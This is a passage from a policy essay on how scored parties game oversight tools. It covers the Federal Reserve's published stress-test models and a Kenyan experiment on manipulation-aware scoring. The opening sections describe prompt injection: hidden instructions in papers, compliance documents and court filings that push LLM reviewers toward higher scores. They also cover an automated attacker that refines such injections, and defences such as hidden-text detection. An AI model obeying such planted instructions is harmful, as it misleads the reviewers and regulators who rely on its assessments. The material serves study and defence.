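*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) focused on papers that had scored below 8 without any hidden text. Hidden instructions led several models to give substantially higher scores and milder criticism. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was far more resistant. Its scores rose in 9.5% of cases and reached 8 or more in 1.8%. Repeating the instruction did not reliably make it more effective, but its wording and position in the document mattered a great deal.

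Scientific papers are quite different from regulatory filings. The closest test to filings is *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, 2026), which tried prompt injection on models that write industrial compliance documents, such as safety data sheets and quality-control records. The injections' success again varied significantly between models, so an overseer would have to test the model it uses and retest whenever it changes models.

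### Defences against hidden text

The simplest defence is to look for text that people cannot see, as the tool *PhantomLint* (2025) does. *ChatGPT* (2025), a paper on AI peer review, describes an earlier method that looks for a mismatch that reveals hidden content, then uses a second program to check whether that content is an instruction. An overseer could go further and give the model only an image of the page, so that it sees what a human reader would see.

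Neither approach deals with a visible instruction, which a firm could put in an appendix that no official has time to read. A detector of hidden text also finds nothing if a firm chooses wording that it knows the model scores favorably, as the listed companies did with the finance list.

The overseer's own instructions to the model may help counter hidden text. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) reports that hidden text had no effect when the reviewer explicitly asked the model for criticism. The test was informal, however, and a tool that only looks for faults would be unfair to good papers.

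A defence that works against simple instructions may fail against better ones. *SafeReview* trained a language model to write attacks and improve them by trial and error. These attacks worked even on the specialised system that had barely reacted to simple instructions. That system combined the scores of four separate AI reviewers, so an attack had to sway several at once. An attacker built on a different, fairly small model still achieved a false-positive rate of 42.6%. Practising like this requires a copy of the tool or something similar, which gives overseers a reason to limit how many trial documents outsiders can submit.

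### From court filings to regulators

In May 2026 a Brazilian labour court sanctioned two lawyers who had hidden text in a petition. *Prompt Injection Hacking*, a briefing by the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend, calls this the first reported judicial sanction for this technique.

The first known American case followed in Connecticut that summer. A man suing a weight-loss surgery company without a lawyer hid instructions in his filings that told any AI system to produce only output that favoured him. According to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, the court noticed that two documents had more white space than his others. He hid more messages in later filings. The judge called it "serious litigation abuse" and barred him from filing electronically, as SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection in court* (2026) reported.

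Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge* stresses that a person, not a security system, found the hidden text. The clue was an odd gap on the page, which a more careful litigant might not have left. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana judge, had warned a year earlier that hidden text could bias an AI summary or "skew a compliance check". An August 2026 article on Techdirt's *prompt injection* page adds that when lawyers tested the technique, some models detected and flagged it, but others did not.

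Regulators have begun to use language models to process what firms send them. The US Food and Drug Administration announced in June 2025 that its staff were using a model called Elsa to speed up reviews of clinical trial plans and identify high-priority targets for inspection. The agency said the model does not train on data from the companies it regulates. This should prevent those companies from poisoning the model through their submissions, as spammers try to poison mail filters by sending them false labels. It does not protect against instructions hidden in a submission, which work without any retraining.

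Kilpatrick Townsend lists compliance-monitoring software as a possible target of prompt injection. It also notes that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, ranked the technique the top risk for language-model applications in 2025. That ranking is for software developers in general, not for agencies that score the firms they regulate.

There seems to be no public case of a regulated firm hiding instructions in a submission to its regulator. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a successful attempt might never be discovered. But firms have good reason to hesitate, since a hidden instruction stays in the regulator's files and is very hard to explain away. A company that merely avoids the word "declined" can always say that it preferred another word.

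## The Federal Reserve's decision to publish its stress test models

Investment advisers have to guess how the SEC's tool analyzes their forms, but the largest American banks can look up the equations that help determine how much capital they need. Capital is money from a bank's shareholders, which absorbs losses before depositors or lenders lose anything. Banks usually want less of it than their regulators do, because they find it more expensive to fund loans with capital than with borrowed money.

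The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank and the supervisor of these banks, long kept the details of its stress test equations confidential, partly because it feared that banks would exploit them. It released them for comment in the autumn of 2025. Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Fed's Board voted 6 to 1 on September 30, 2026, to seek public input on its models and scenarios every year. Like Medicare's insurers, the banks now have access through lawful publication.

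### How the test sets a bank's capital

After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, Congress required the Fed to test whether large banks could survive a severe recession. Banks with at least $250 billion in assets take the test every year, and many smaller ones take it every other year. The Fed writes a scenario with 28 variables, such as unemployment and house prices. The banks report details of their loans, securities and income on a set of forms called the FR Y-14, which the Federal Reserve (2026) renewed in May for another three years. The Fed's models then project the losses and revenue each bank would have in that scenario.

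The result is a path for the bank's capital ratio, which is its capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. That denominator counts an asset more heavily if regulators consider it riskier. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the proposal that led to the new rules, gives the formula for turning this path into a requirement called the stress capital buffer:

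buffer = starting ratio − lowest projected ratio + four quarters of planned dividends

Suppose a bank's capital ratio starts at 12% and falls to 9% in the imagined recession, and the bank plans dividends worth 0.5% of its risk-weighted assets. Its buffer is then 3.5%. Adding the basic minimum of 4.5% gives a requirement of 8%, or $40 billion for a bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets. The very largest banks face a further surcharge. If the models had projected a fall of 2.5 points instead of 3, the bank would need $2.5 billion less capital. The buffer cannot go below 2.5%, so a bank already at that floor gains nothing from a better result.

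### Whose data the models learn from

The Fed uses a bank's reports to determine what the bank owns, which affects its score. It also uses some of these reports to fit the models, so a bank might be able to poison the training data. The Fed has fitted its revenue models to financial statements that banks file, and its model of operational losses, such as those from fraud and lawsuits, to losses that banks report. Its credit card model also draws on the banks' account records. For home mortgages and commercial property, it has relied more on loan histories from commercial data vendors, which a tested bank would find harder to influence.

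The Fed generally fits one model to pooled data from many lenders, which limits how much one bank could gain by submitting false data. Two banks with identical portfolios get identical loss projections. If 20 banks supplied equal numbers of records and one understated its losses by 30%, the pooled loss rate would fall by only 1.5%, for example from 6% to 5.91%. The bank would have committed a serious offence for a small benefit shared with its 19 rivals. A bank with a quarter of the records could lower the rate to 5.55%, so pooling protects less in a concentrated business such as credit cards.

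Pooling also gives little protection where a projection depends on the bank's own history. Fed staff Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025) proposed changes to address how sensitive the revenue projections were to a firm's recent performance in a memo to the Board, *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*. A bank that made its recent results look better than they were could have improved its own projection without changing the coefficients.

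Publication helps a bank improve its results by buying different assets, which is legal and simpler than poisoning the models. It does little to help a bank poison them, since the bank's share of the data stays the same.

### From the lawsuit to the final rules

The Fed had published partial information for years, including the general structure of each model and a list of its most important variables. In December 2024, it announced that it would disclose much more and take public comment. Banking groups sued soon afterwards. According to American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years*, they argued that the Fed had to put its scenarios through notice and comment, in which US agencies publish a draft rule and consider public responses before adopting it.

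In April 2025 the Fed proposed averaging the results, and that October it proposed full disclosure of its models. The documentation would generally give each model's equations, variables, coefficients, assumptions and limitations, and the alternatives the staff had considered. The October proposal also explained how the Fed would choose values for more of the scenario's variables, so outsiders could better predict the next scenario.

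The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025) described the timetable. Combined with the dates in the staff memo, it gives the following test year:

| Date | Step in the proposed calendar |
|---|---|
| September 30 | Date of the balance sheets that the Fed tests, previously December 31 |
| Around October 15 | Fed publishes draft scenarios, with at least 30 days for comment |
| By February 15 | Fed publishes final scenarios |
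| By May 15 | Fed publishes full model documentation |
| June | Fed publishes each bank's results |

If the Fed had kept December 31 as the balance sheet date, a bank could have read the draft scenario in October and spent ten weeks selling assets that would do badly under it. With the earlier date, most of the positions used in the test are already fixed when the scenario appears.

The Fed would also seek comment on any material change to a model before using it. To be material, a change must be able to move one bank's projected capital ratio by 0.2 percentage points, or all banks' ratios by 0.1 points on average. It must also involve a new model or a conceptual change to an old one, so refitting the same equations to newer data would presumably not count.

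*美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, by 鲍 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the final rules largely follow the proposals. From 2028, a bank tested in two consecutive years will have a buffer based on the average of its two latest results. The Fed chose 2028 so that the average would include only results from models that had been through public comment. It expects the changes to make capital requirements about 50% less volatile without materially changing their overall level.

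Averaging alone could produce a reduction of that size. If results fluctuate independently from year to year, a two-year average changes each year by half the gap between the newest result and the one it replaces, so its typical change is half that of a single year's result. But averaging does not make gaming less profitable, because a bank that makes one year's result look better than it should gets half the benefit in each of two years.

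### A bank with two kinds of loan

Suppose a bank has $100 billion of loans, all of type A, and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets. In a severe recession it would lose 6% of the loans, and the Fed's model correctly projects 6%. The bank could lend instead to type B borrowers, who pay one percentage point more in interest. It would lose 8% of those loans in the same recession, but the model projects only 4%.

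| Loans in B | Projected loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $6.0 billion | $6.0 billion |
| $20 billion | $5.6 billion | $6.4 billion |
| All $100 billion | $4.0 billion | $8.0 billion |

With revenue and dividends unchanged, moving $20 billion from A to B lowers the bank's buffer by 0.4 points. The bank then needs $400 million less capital, even though its losses in a recession would be $400 million higher. It also earns $200 million more interest a year.

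The bank reported everything truthfully, but it really did change its loans, so Bambauer and Zarsky would classify this as altered conduct. This is worse for the overseer than many false reports, because a factory does not become more dangerous by lying about its overdue machine checks.

The bank doesn't need to know that the model is wrong, either. It only has to notice that type B loans pay well and use little capital, which a loan officer could see as an ordinary business opportunity. Because the Fed applies the same equations to every bank, other banks would see the same opportunity. They would then all take losses at the same time, in the recession that the test was supposed to prepare them for.

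### Barr's case

Only one Fed governor, Michael Barr, voted against the October 2025 proposals. He had worked at the Treasury when it helped launch the first stress test in 2009. In his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025), he predicted "overly optimistic projections", partly because of gaming and partly because the Fed was choosing less conservative models. He had argued this at greater length a month earlier in a speech, *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025).

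Barr expects banks to move into assets whose risk the models understate. The staff who recommended disclosure conceded part of this. In their memo, they warned of a "model monoculture", in which banks adopt the Fed's model as their own and so share its blind spots. They also warned that the Fed might be slow to change a model while risks built up in areas the test treats leniently.

GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, quotes the reply that supervisors can watch for changes in a bank's portfolio during regular examinations. Type B loans would show up in the bank's reports, unlike the cotton hidden in an air sampler. But an examiner who sees more type B lending still has to recognise that it is riskier than the model implies, and if the Fed knew that, it could correct the model. Lenders outside the test might provide a more useful warning. If tested banks were rushing into a kind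 of loan that other lenders were avoiding, the Fed would have a reason to check its projection.

Barr also worries that banks will temporarily make their balance sheets look safer on the test date. A bank can't briefly replace its mortgages, but it can sell securities and buy them back. For banks with large trading businesses, the Fed adds a sudden market crash to the scenario and applies it to their positions on a date it chooses. The staff proposed a wider range of possible dates, and the final rules provide for two different crashes a year, with the worse result counting. Both changes make it harder to arrange trading positions for a single event, but they don't help with ordinary loans, which are tested on a known date.

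His third objection is that the models will stop changing. Suppose the Fed discovers in the spring of 2029 that type B loans lose 8%, not 4%. For the bank with $20 billion of them, the correction adds 0.8 percentage points to the projected fall in capital, four times the threshold for a material change. The Fed must draft the change, take comments and respond, so it might not use the new model until the 2030 test. Averaging would then apply only half the correction that year and the rest in 2031, although the bank could have bought the loans in a week.

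Barr thought the delay began in February 2026, when the Board kept buffers at their existing levels until 2027 instead of recalculating them from that year's test. He dissented again, calling those levels outdated in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (Barr, 2026). According to Bloomberg Government's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026), Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, wanted to wait for public comments before setting new levels. A pause during the change of system is weak evidence of how the permanent system will work, but it shows how consultation can delay a new capital requirement.

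### The case for publishing

Bowman considers the old system unfair. In a statement reported by the ABA Banking Journal (2025), she complained that results swung unreasonably from year to year and that banks had no meaningful way to appeal. In RegReport's *Fed opens stress tests to public comment* (2025), she adds that firms should be subject to clear rules and that the public should be able to scrutinise capital requirements. Her argument would still have some force even if disclosure led to a little gaming, since a bank that must raise billions of dollars because of an equation has a legitimate interest in knowing whether it contains a mistake.

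There are also two practical arguments for publishing the models. Banks can plan better if they know how much capital a new line of business will require, and the Fed's staff think banks may lend more as a result. Outside experts can also find errors in the models. The banks' trade groups welcomed the final rules on both grounds, according to 鲍.

Senator Elizabeth Warren rejects the planning argument. "Certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide," she said in a statement quoted by Banking Dive. Her objection is stronger against a predictable scenario than against a published model, because real recessions don't follow a test scenario, and a bank that knows roughly what the next test will contain has less reason to prepare for anything else.

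Whether comments make the models more accurate depends on who comments. A bank has a financial reason to report an error that makes its loans look too risky and to keep quiet about one that makes them look too safe. Suppose a model has ten errors, five in each direction, and banks report only the five that hurt them. Once the Fed corrects those, the model is more accurate on average but too lenient. Academics and watchdog groups could report the other five, but they don't have the banks' loan data or, usually, enough staff. The banks' trade associations answered the October proposal with a joint letter, available from the securities industry group SIFMA (2026). Commenting thus gives scored parties a lawful way to change the tool itself, which the Medicare insurers could not do by submitting diagnoses.

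The early direction of change is compatible with Barr's suspicion. Risk.net's *DFAST model changes would boost capital ratios* reports the Fed's calculation that its proposed model changes would have raised banks' capital ratios under stress by an average of 0.29 points in the previous two years. But the Fed's staff did not expect the model and scenario changes together to alter capital requirements materially, and a change that raises ratios may also be correct. The figure is weak evidence about gaming, because the Fed calculated it on portfolios that banks held before they could see the equations.

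### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The United States had already tied capital to a published stress test once. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are companies that buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee investors against the borrowers' defaults. In 1992 Congress created a regulator for them, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and told it to design a stress test that outsiders could run. The rule was in force from 2002, and the companies passed the test until the summer of 2008. The government took control of them that September, and the Treasury eventually provided about $190 billion in support.

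Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, examined how the test predicted losses on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, the companies' main business. They found that OFHEO never updated the model's equations or coefficients while the rule was in force, even though borrowers and loans had changed considerably since the period covered by the model's data. The test also assumed too mild a fall in house prices. Each fault made the test seriously underestimate losses and the capital needed to cover them.

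This supports Barr's fear that the models will stop changing, and the mechanism is plausible. To change an equation written into a regulation, an agency must amend the regulation, and the regulated companies can contest every coefficient.

The precedent is weaker evidence that companies will exploit a published model. A test with old coefficients and a mild scenario would have understated losses even if neither company had read it, and a secret test could also use too mild a scenario. Evidence of gaming would have to show that the companies bought particular loans because the model required too little capital for them.

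The Fed has also avoided the most rigid version of OFHEO's arrangement. In its 2025 proposal, it put the model documentation on its website and only the procedure for disclosure and comment in its regulations. It asked the public whether the regulations should contain the models themselves, which would have been much closer to the 2002 rule. The Fed can still refit its coefficients every year, and OFHEO's failure to do so was half of what went wrong.

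### What banks did when the models were secret

The stress test results were largely predictable even while the models were secret. *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (Glasserman and Tangirala, 2016) found that the losses projected for each bank in 2013 and 2014 were almost perfectly correlated, so a bank could forecast much of its next result from the last one. Without the published coefficients, however, it would struggle to predict how the models would treat a type of loan it had never held.

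Banks also changed their lending in response to the secret tests. *Stress Tests and Small Business Lending* (Cortés, Demyanyk and colleagues, 2020) found that banks affected by the tests made fewer small business loans and charged more for them. The cuts fell mainly on risky borrowers, and smaller banks outside the tests took over some of the business. If the loans were as risky as the Fed's models implied, the banks became safer, so this wasn't gaming. But it shows that a capital charge from a stress test can change a bank's lending, which is the first half of the mechanism in the type B example.

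The evidence on test dates is more worrying. *An Examination of Bank Behavior around Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (Cornett, Minnick and colleagues, 2020) found that tested banks looked relatively stronger than other banks in the quarter whose data the test started from, and that the difference later reversed. Banks dressing up their accounts would produce this pattern, but tested banks are also much larger than the rest and may differ from them in other ways that vary over the year.

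European banks had even more control because they ran the stress test models themselves, under rules set by the regulator. *Modeling Your Stress Away* (Niepmann and Stebunovs, 2018) compares the European tests of 2014 and 2016 and estimates how much each bank's projected losses would have changed if its models had stayed the same. The banks facing the largest increases from the new scenario also made the model changes that reduced projected losses most. Banks can't change the Fed's models this way because the Fed still owns and runs them, so publishing the models gives banks much less control than the European system did.

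All of this evidence predates the new rules. It indicates that some gaming is likely, but it can't show how much more a bank will game the tests once it has the coefficients.

### When secrecy helps

*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) analyses mathematically whether a regulator should reveal its stress test model. In this analysis, a bank that knows the model invests in whatever will pass, including assets that are bad for society. If the model is secret, the bank may avoid a good investment for fear of failing the test. The regulator can reduce that fear by making the secret test easier. Even so, revealing some information can be the better policy, for example when capital shortfalls do little damage.

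Secrecy therefore has a drawback that Barr's argument tends to leave out. In the earlier example, a third type of loan might lose only 3% in a recession, but a bank that couldn't see the model might expect a projection of 6% and refuse to lend. Whether this drawback outweighs the harm from gaming depends on how often the Fed's models are wrong and by how much, which cannot be determined from the theory.

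Cofone and Strandburg doubt that disclosing a scoring tool usually leads to harmful gaming. They assess the risk by asking how closely the tool's proxies track what the overseer wants to know, how easily the scored parties can change those proxies, and whether the changes would lead to mistaken decisions. Their scepticism is persuasive for a tool that relies on a person's age or ten years of repayments, but much less persuasive for bank stress tests. Banks employ people to rearrange their assets and can change many of them quickly, and the Federal Reserve's decision will be mistaken wherever its model understates a risk. By Cofone and Strandburg's own criteria, a stress test is one of the few cases where disclosure can do harm.

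Bambauer and Zarsky are more worried about gaming in general and how overseers respond to it. An overseer whose tool has been gamed may add new proxies, demand more data or change the rule, which burdens honest parties as well. If the Fed suspected banks of exploiting low loss projections, it could add a margin to every loss rate, but a bank with ordinary loans would then need extra capital because of its rivals' actions.

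Hiding a tool can also cause mistakes. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies tools whose designers expect people to game them. Suppose an overseer wants to pass everyone who deserves at least 60 points, and knows that anyone who has seen the rule can add 10 points by harmless presentation. It therefore sets the pass mark at 70. If the rule is public, a person who deserves 65 submits 75 and passes, while one who deserves 55 submits 65 and fails. If the rule is secret, the first person may submit an honest 65 and fail. The paper calls the extra error from secrecy the "price of opacity" and gives conditions under which it is positive.

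Their argument only partly applies to banks. A person who adds 10 points of presentation is exactly as deserving as before, but a bank that moves into type B loans becomes riskier. An overseer cannot correct for this added risk by raising the pass mark, because that would give banks another reason to look for underpriced risk.

The Federal Reserve could also choose who sees its models, an option that much of this dispute overlooks. It could show the full equations to congressional auditors or to academics under a duty of confidentiality, and show banks only the general structure. Independent experts could then look for errors in both directions, including those that banks would rather leave uncorrected. This would address much of the argument about accuracy, but it would not help banks plan their capital and would only partly satisfy Bowman's demand for public scrutiny. As the KPMG case showed,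 people with confidential access may also later work for the scored party.

In a September 2026 speech summarised by the financial news site CFi.CN, Bowman said that the Fed would also use stress testing to alert supervisors confidentially to possible weaknesses at banks. A bank can't prepare for those findings by reading the published models. The findings don't set the bank's capital buffer, so they will help only if a supervisor acts on them.

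Barr favours making the test non-binding, raising minimum capital requirements and leaving supervisors to deal with risks peculiar to one bank, according to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*. With no capital at stake, a bank would gain much less by gaming the test, and the Fed could change its models freely. But a higher minimum still depends on public risk weights, which banks can also exploit, and supervisory discretion is open to Bowman's complaint that outsiders cannot check the requirements. The Bank Policy Institute, one of the groups that sued, told Banking Dive that Barr's approach was poor policy and inconsistent with the law.

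## A field experiment in Kenya with scores designed to be known

An experiment in Nairobi measured how much accuracy a scoring tool loses when the people it scores learn the rule. The dispute over the Federal Reserve's models has lacked such a measurement, though the tool in Nairobi was far simpler. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) paid smartphone owners according to how they used their phones, and told only some of them the rule. They also tested rules designed on the assumption that people would know and try to exploit them. The paper was published in 2026 in the *American Economic Review*, a leading economics journal, according to EconPapers.

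The experiment imitated digital credit, in which a lender uses data from an applicant's phone to decide whether to make a small loan. In 2018 about 27% of Kenyan adults owed money on such a loan. Some borrowers had already learned to game the lenders. One man used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for several months, worked out what its tool rewarded, took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

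Financial regulations kept the researchers from making loans themselves. Instead, they paid people to use their phones the way a particular kind of person would, such as a high earner.

### Putting a price on each behaviour

The researchers worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, and recruited 1,557 adults who installed a phone app. The app recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, including calls, texts, battery level and time spent in other apps. Every Wednesday it offered each participant a new "challenge", and participants received their earnings by mobile money a week later.

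In some weeks the challenge was to do nothing special, which showed how people used their phones when nobody paid them to change. In other weeks, the app offered to pay a randomly chosen amount for a single behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. Comparing the two kinds of week showed how easily people could change that behaviour. An extra cent per text led participants to send about 25 more texts a week, although the margin of error was wide. An extra cent for each person they called during working hours raised the number of people called by only 0.5.

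Björkegren and colleagues used these responses to estimate how hard each behaviour was to change. Texts were easier to change than calls, and outgoing calls were easier than incoming ones, which require someone else to ring. The average length of a participant's calls hardly changed. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability could change a behaviour twice as easily as someone at the 10th.

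### How far a person shifts

Suppose a person's score is paid in money, and each unit of some behaviour adds a fixed weight to it. The person can shift the behaviour away from its natural level, but each further unit of shift takes more effort than the last. The model represents this with a cost that grows with the square of the shift:

payoff = weight × (natural level + shift) − ½ × cost × shift²

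The person keeps going until the next unit takes as much effort as it earns. At that point, cost × shift equals the weight, so

shift = weight ÷ cost

The shift is therefore large if the weight is high or the cost is low. For texts, the estimated cost is 0.035 cents per text squared, so a weight of 1 cent should produce about 29 extra texts, close to the 25 the researchers measured. For outgoing calls, the cost is 0.48, so the same weight should produce about two extra calls. Chang and colleagues' model of Medicare insurers uses the same formula, with a weight of 1 and a cost of 2λ.

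An ordinary statistical method chooses the weights that best predict the right answer from people's natural behaviour, as if nobody would shift. Björkegren and colleagues' manipulation-aware method chooses the weights that will predict best after everyone has shifted. With one behaviour, it minimises the average of

(right answer − constant − weight × (natural level + weight ÷ cost))²

The weight appears twice because it affects both the score and the behaviour.

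Gaming doesn't reduce accuracy if everyone does it equally. If every participant sends 29 extra texts, the designer can lower the constant by the value of 29 texts, and the scores are as accurate as before. The errors come from differences in people's ability to game, because the designer can't tell someone who normally texts a lot from someone who is texting for the money.

### Two behaviours that predict equally well

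Suppose a lender wants to know a borrower's true quality, which is the sum of the natural levels of two behaviours, A and B. These levels vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 10 points, so they are equally informative. Half of the borrowers cannot change either behaviour. The other half can change A more easily than B, and they shift A by 20 times its weight in the score and B by twice its weight.

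The ordinary method gives both behaviours a weight of 1. The borrowers who can game then add 20 points through A and 2 through B, which raises the average score by 11 points, so the lender subtracts 11 from every score. Those who gamed still score 11 points too high, and the others score 11 too low.

| Rule | Weight on A | Weight on B | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 11.0 points |
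| Drop the cheap behaviour | 0 | 1 | 10.0 points |
| Manipulation-aware | 0.56 | 0.93 | 6.0 points |

Dropping A removes most of the gaming but also half of the information. Reducing its weight works better because gaming falls faster than the weight does. If the lender halves the weight on A, borrowers shift A half as far and each unit of shift earns half as many points, so the points from gaming A fall by three-quarters, from 20 to 5.

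Overseers often drop an input, as the Medicare agency did with angina. In simulations with the Kenyan data, Björkegren and colleagues found that excluding the most easily changed behaviours made rules harder to game but in some cases less accurate, because those behaviours still contained useful information.

### Hidden and disclosed rules

In the last phase of the experiment, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it classified them as, for example, high earners. Payments followed either an ordinary rule or a manipulation-aware one, each based on at most three behaviours. Some participants knew only the goal. Others also saw the rule's weights and had a calculator that showed what they would earn for any number of calls or texts.

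The ordinary income rule added 0.63 cents for each call a participant made and 0.07 cents for each text received, and deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent. The manipulation-aware rule added 0.54 cents for each call, almost as much as the ordinary rule, but deducted only 0.11 cents for each text sent. Instead of texts received, it used evening texts, which are harder to change.

The researchers measured error as the typical gap between what the app paid and what it should have paid, given the person's actual characteristics. Across all the traits they tested, the errors were:

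| Rule | Hidden | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Manipulation-aware | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure increased the ordinary rule's error by 23%. The disclosed manipulation-aware rule had an error 9.3% higher than the hidden ordinary rule, so changing the method removed 59% of the increase caused by disclosure. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 96%. Part of the improvement comes from the new method being slightly more accurate even when hidden. The manipulation-aware rule performed 11% worse when disclosed than when hidden.

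Once both rules were public, the manipulation-aware rule's error was 11% lower than the other rule's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). The income challenge alone had too few participants to show a reliable difference.

The 23% is probably too high for a typical scoring tool. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain that they favoured traits for which the two methods produced clearly different rules. They acknowledge that this tends to select rules more sensitive to gaming. They did not include this criterion in the plan they registered before the experiment.

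The hidden rules may also have worked better than they would have over a longer period. Participants who knew only the goal mostly guessed wrong, and 61% of the measured changes in their behaviour went against the rule. When participants were told the rule, 75% of the changes went in the rewarded direction. But participants had only a week for each challenge, whereas the man with the SIM cards had months. If people can gradually work out a hidden rule from its results, disclosing it reduces accuracy by less than the experiment suggests.

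The rules were not very accurate even before disclosure. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, which reduces the typical error by just over 1% compared with paying everyone the same amount. Disclosure raised the ordinary income rule's error by nearly 4%. If that estimate is right, paying everyone the same amount would have been more accurate than publishing the ordinary rule, but the sample is too small to be sure.

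The model of gaming was better at choosing rules than at predicting their errors. It predicted an error of $4.02 for the disclosed manipulation-aware rules, close to the actual $4.13, but $7.78 for the ordinary ones, far above the actual $4.64. Participants gamed the ordinary rules much less effectively than the model assumed.

### Strategic classification

Computer scientists call this kind of problem strategic classification, after a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and colleagues. The designer announces a rule, and each person decides whether changing their data is worth it. If everyone can fake the same number of points, the designer can raise the pass mark by that much, as in Ghalme and colleagues' example.

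The problem becomes much harder with many inputs and more complicated costs. According to Björkegren and colleagues, Hardt's paper proved that finding even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do it efficiently for all large problems. The paper also gave an efficient method for certain kinds of cost, and the costs assumed in Kenya belong to the class it studied. Earlier work was theoretical, and Björkegren and colleagues believe they were the first to try such a rule on real people with an incentive to game it.

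In *Improving Information*, the economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik studied how to design a scoring rule when people differ in their ability to game it. They found that the designer does best by deliberately giving the data less weight than the rule that best fits the observed data would.

### Why refitting stops at a different rule

Many overseers would deal with gaming by refitting the tool to newer data. In the example with A and B, the lender starts with a weight of 1 on A. After borrowers game the rule, A predicts quality less well, so refitting lowers the weight to 0.45. Borrowers then have less reason to game A, and A becomes more informative again. The next refit raises the weight to 0.80, the following one lowers it to 0.57, and the weight eventually settles near 0.66.

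That is still higher than the best weight of 0.56. Each refit finds the most accurate rule assuming the borrowers' latest behaviour stays fixed. At 0.66, slightly lowering the weight would barely affect accuracy if borrowers behaved as before, so the refit gives no reason to change it. But borrowers would respond to a lower weight by gaming A less, which would make the scores more accurate.

The lender also can't reach a weight of 0.56 and then go back to ordinary refitting. At that weight borrowers game less, so A looks more reliable, and the next refit would raise A's weight to 0.73. To keep the better rule, the lender must commit to a weight that looks too low in its own data.

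Frankel and Kartik give web search rankings and government targeting as cases where a designer can make such a commitment. They contrast these with credit scores in a competitive market, where lenders use the score in whatever way is most accurate at the time. A lender that relied less on the score would presumably lose good borrowers to a rival that didn't. A regulator has no such rival, and it can refit its coefficients to new data with a method that allows for gaming, rather than freeze them as the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did.

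In the lender's example, the loss from ordinary refitting is small, with a typical error of 6.3 points instead of 6.0, but it can be far larger. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a tool with three inputs, one of them very informative but easy to change, and made gaming ten times easier for half the people. They chose these numbers to show a case in which gaming does great harm. The ordinary rule had a squared error of 0.25 on the data used to fit it and about 4,200 in use. Refitting reduced this to about 1,500, but the next refit brought it back to 4,200, and the rule was still swinging after a thousand rounds. The manipulation-aware rule had an error of about 7.

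The ordinary rule's error never exceeded 2 on the data used for each refit. An overseer that tested each new tool only on last year's records would have thought it accurate every time.

In simulations with the Kenyan data, repeatedly refitting the rule nearly matched the manipulation-aware method after about four rounds, then got worse. For predicting intelligence, it eventually did worse than leaving the rule unchanged. This can happen without anyone trying to poison the training data, because each person games the rule only to improve their own score.

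### Who pays for the gaming

Gaming harms people who don't do it. In the lender's example, borrowers who game the ordinary rule add 22 points to their scores. The effort offsets half of that gain, and they lose the other half when the lender subtracts 11 points from everyone, so they end up no better off than if nobody had gamed. Borrowers who cannot game also lose 11 points, but have no gain to offset the loss.

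The manipulation-aware rule reduces their loss to 4 points. The lender cannot compensate them, because it doesn't know who they are.

If gaming is harder for poorer people, they bear more of this burden. Extra calls cost money, and working out a rule takes time and skill. In Nairobi, participants who rated their technical skills as advanced found it about 9% easier to change their behaviour, but most of the variation in gaming ability had other causes.

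The manipulation-aware method accounts for any link between a person's ability to game and the quality the designer wants to measure. In an aid programme for the poor, for example, it would tend to put less weight on easily changed behaviours if richer applicants were better at changing them. But it is designed to minimise total error, so it may produce large errors for a small group. It also doesn't count the effort people waste on gaming.

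Perez-Richet and Skreta (2026), in *Falsification-proof non-market allocation mechanisms*, include that effort in their analysis. They study goods that an authority gives out by score instead of selling, such as school places or public housing. A rule designed only to give the goods to the right people usually leads some to falsify their data, even if the designer has allowed for it, and this is a heavy burden on them. The rule can also penalise those who find falsifying harder. Perez-Richet and Skreta therefore work out the best rules under which nobody gains by falsifying. They also give a condition under which such a rule is best overall for a planner who cares about both people's welfare and the right allocation.

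The Kenyan rules could not have met that standard. In the experiment's model, the first small change in a behaviour takes almost no effort, so people have a reason to make it whenever the rule gives that behaviour a weight above zero. A linear rule could prevent all gaming only by paying everyone the same.

### From phone users to regulated firms

A manipulation-aware rule depends on accurate estimates of how hard it is for people to change their data. The researchers got these estimates by varying the rewards at random for months. A regulator that scored similar firms with randomly different weights would probably face complaints, and perhaps lawsuits.

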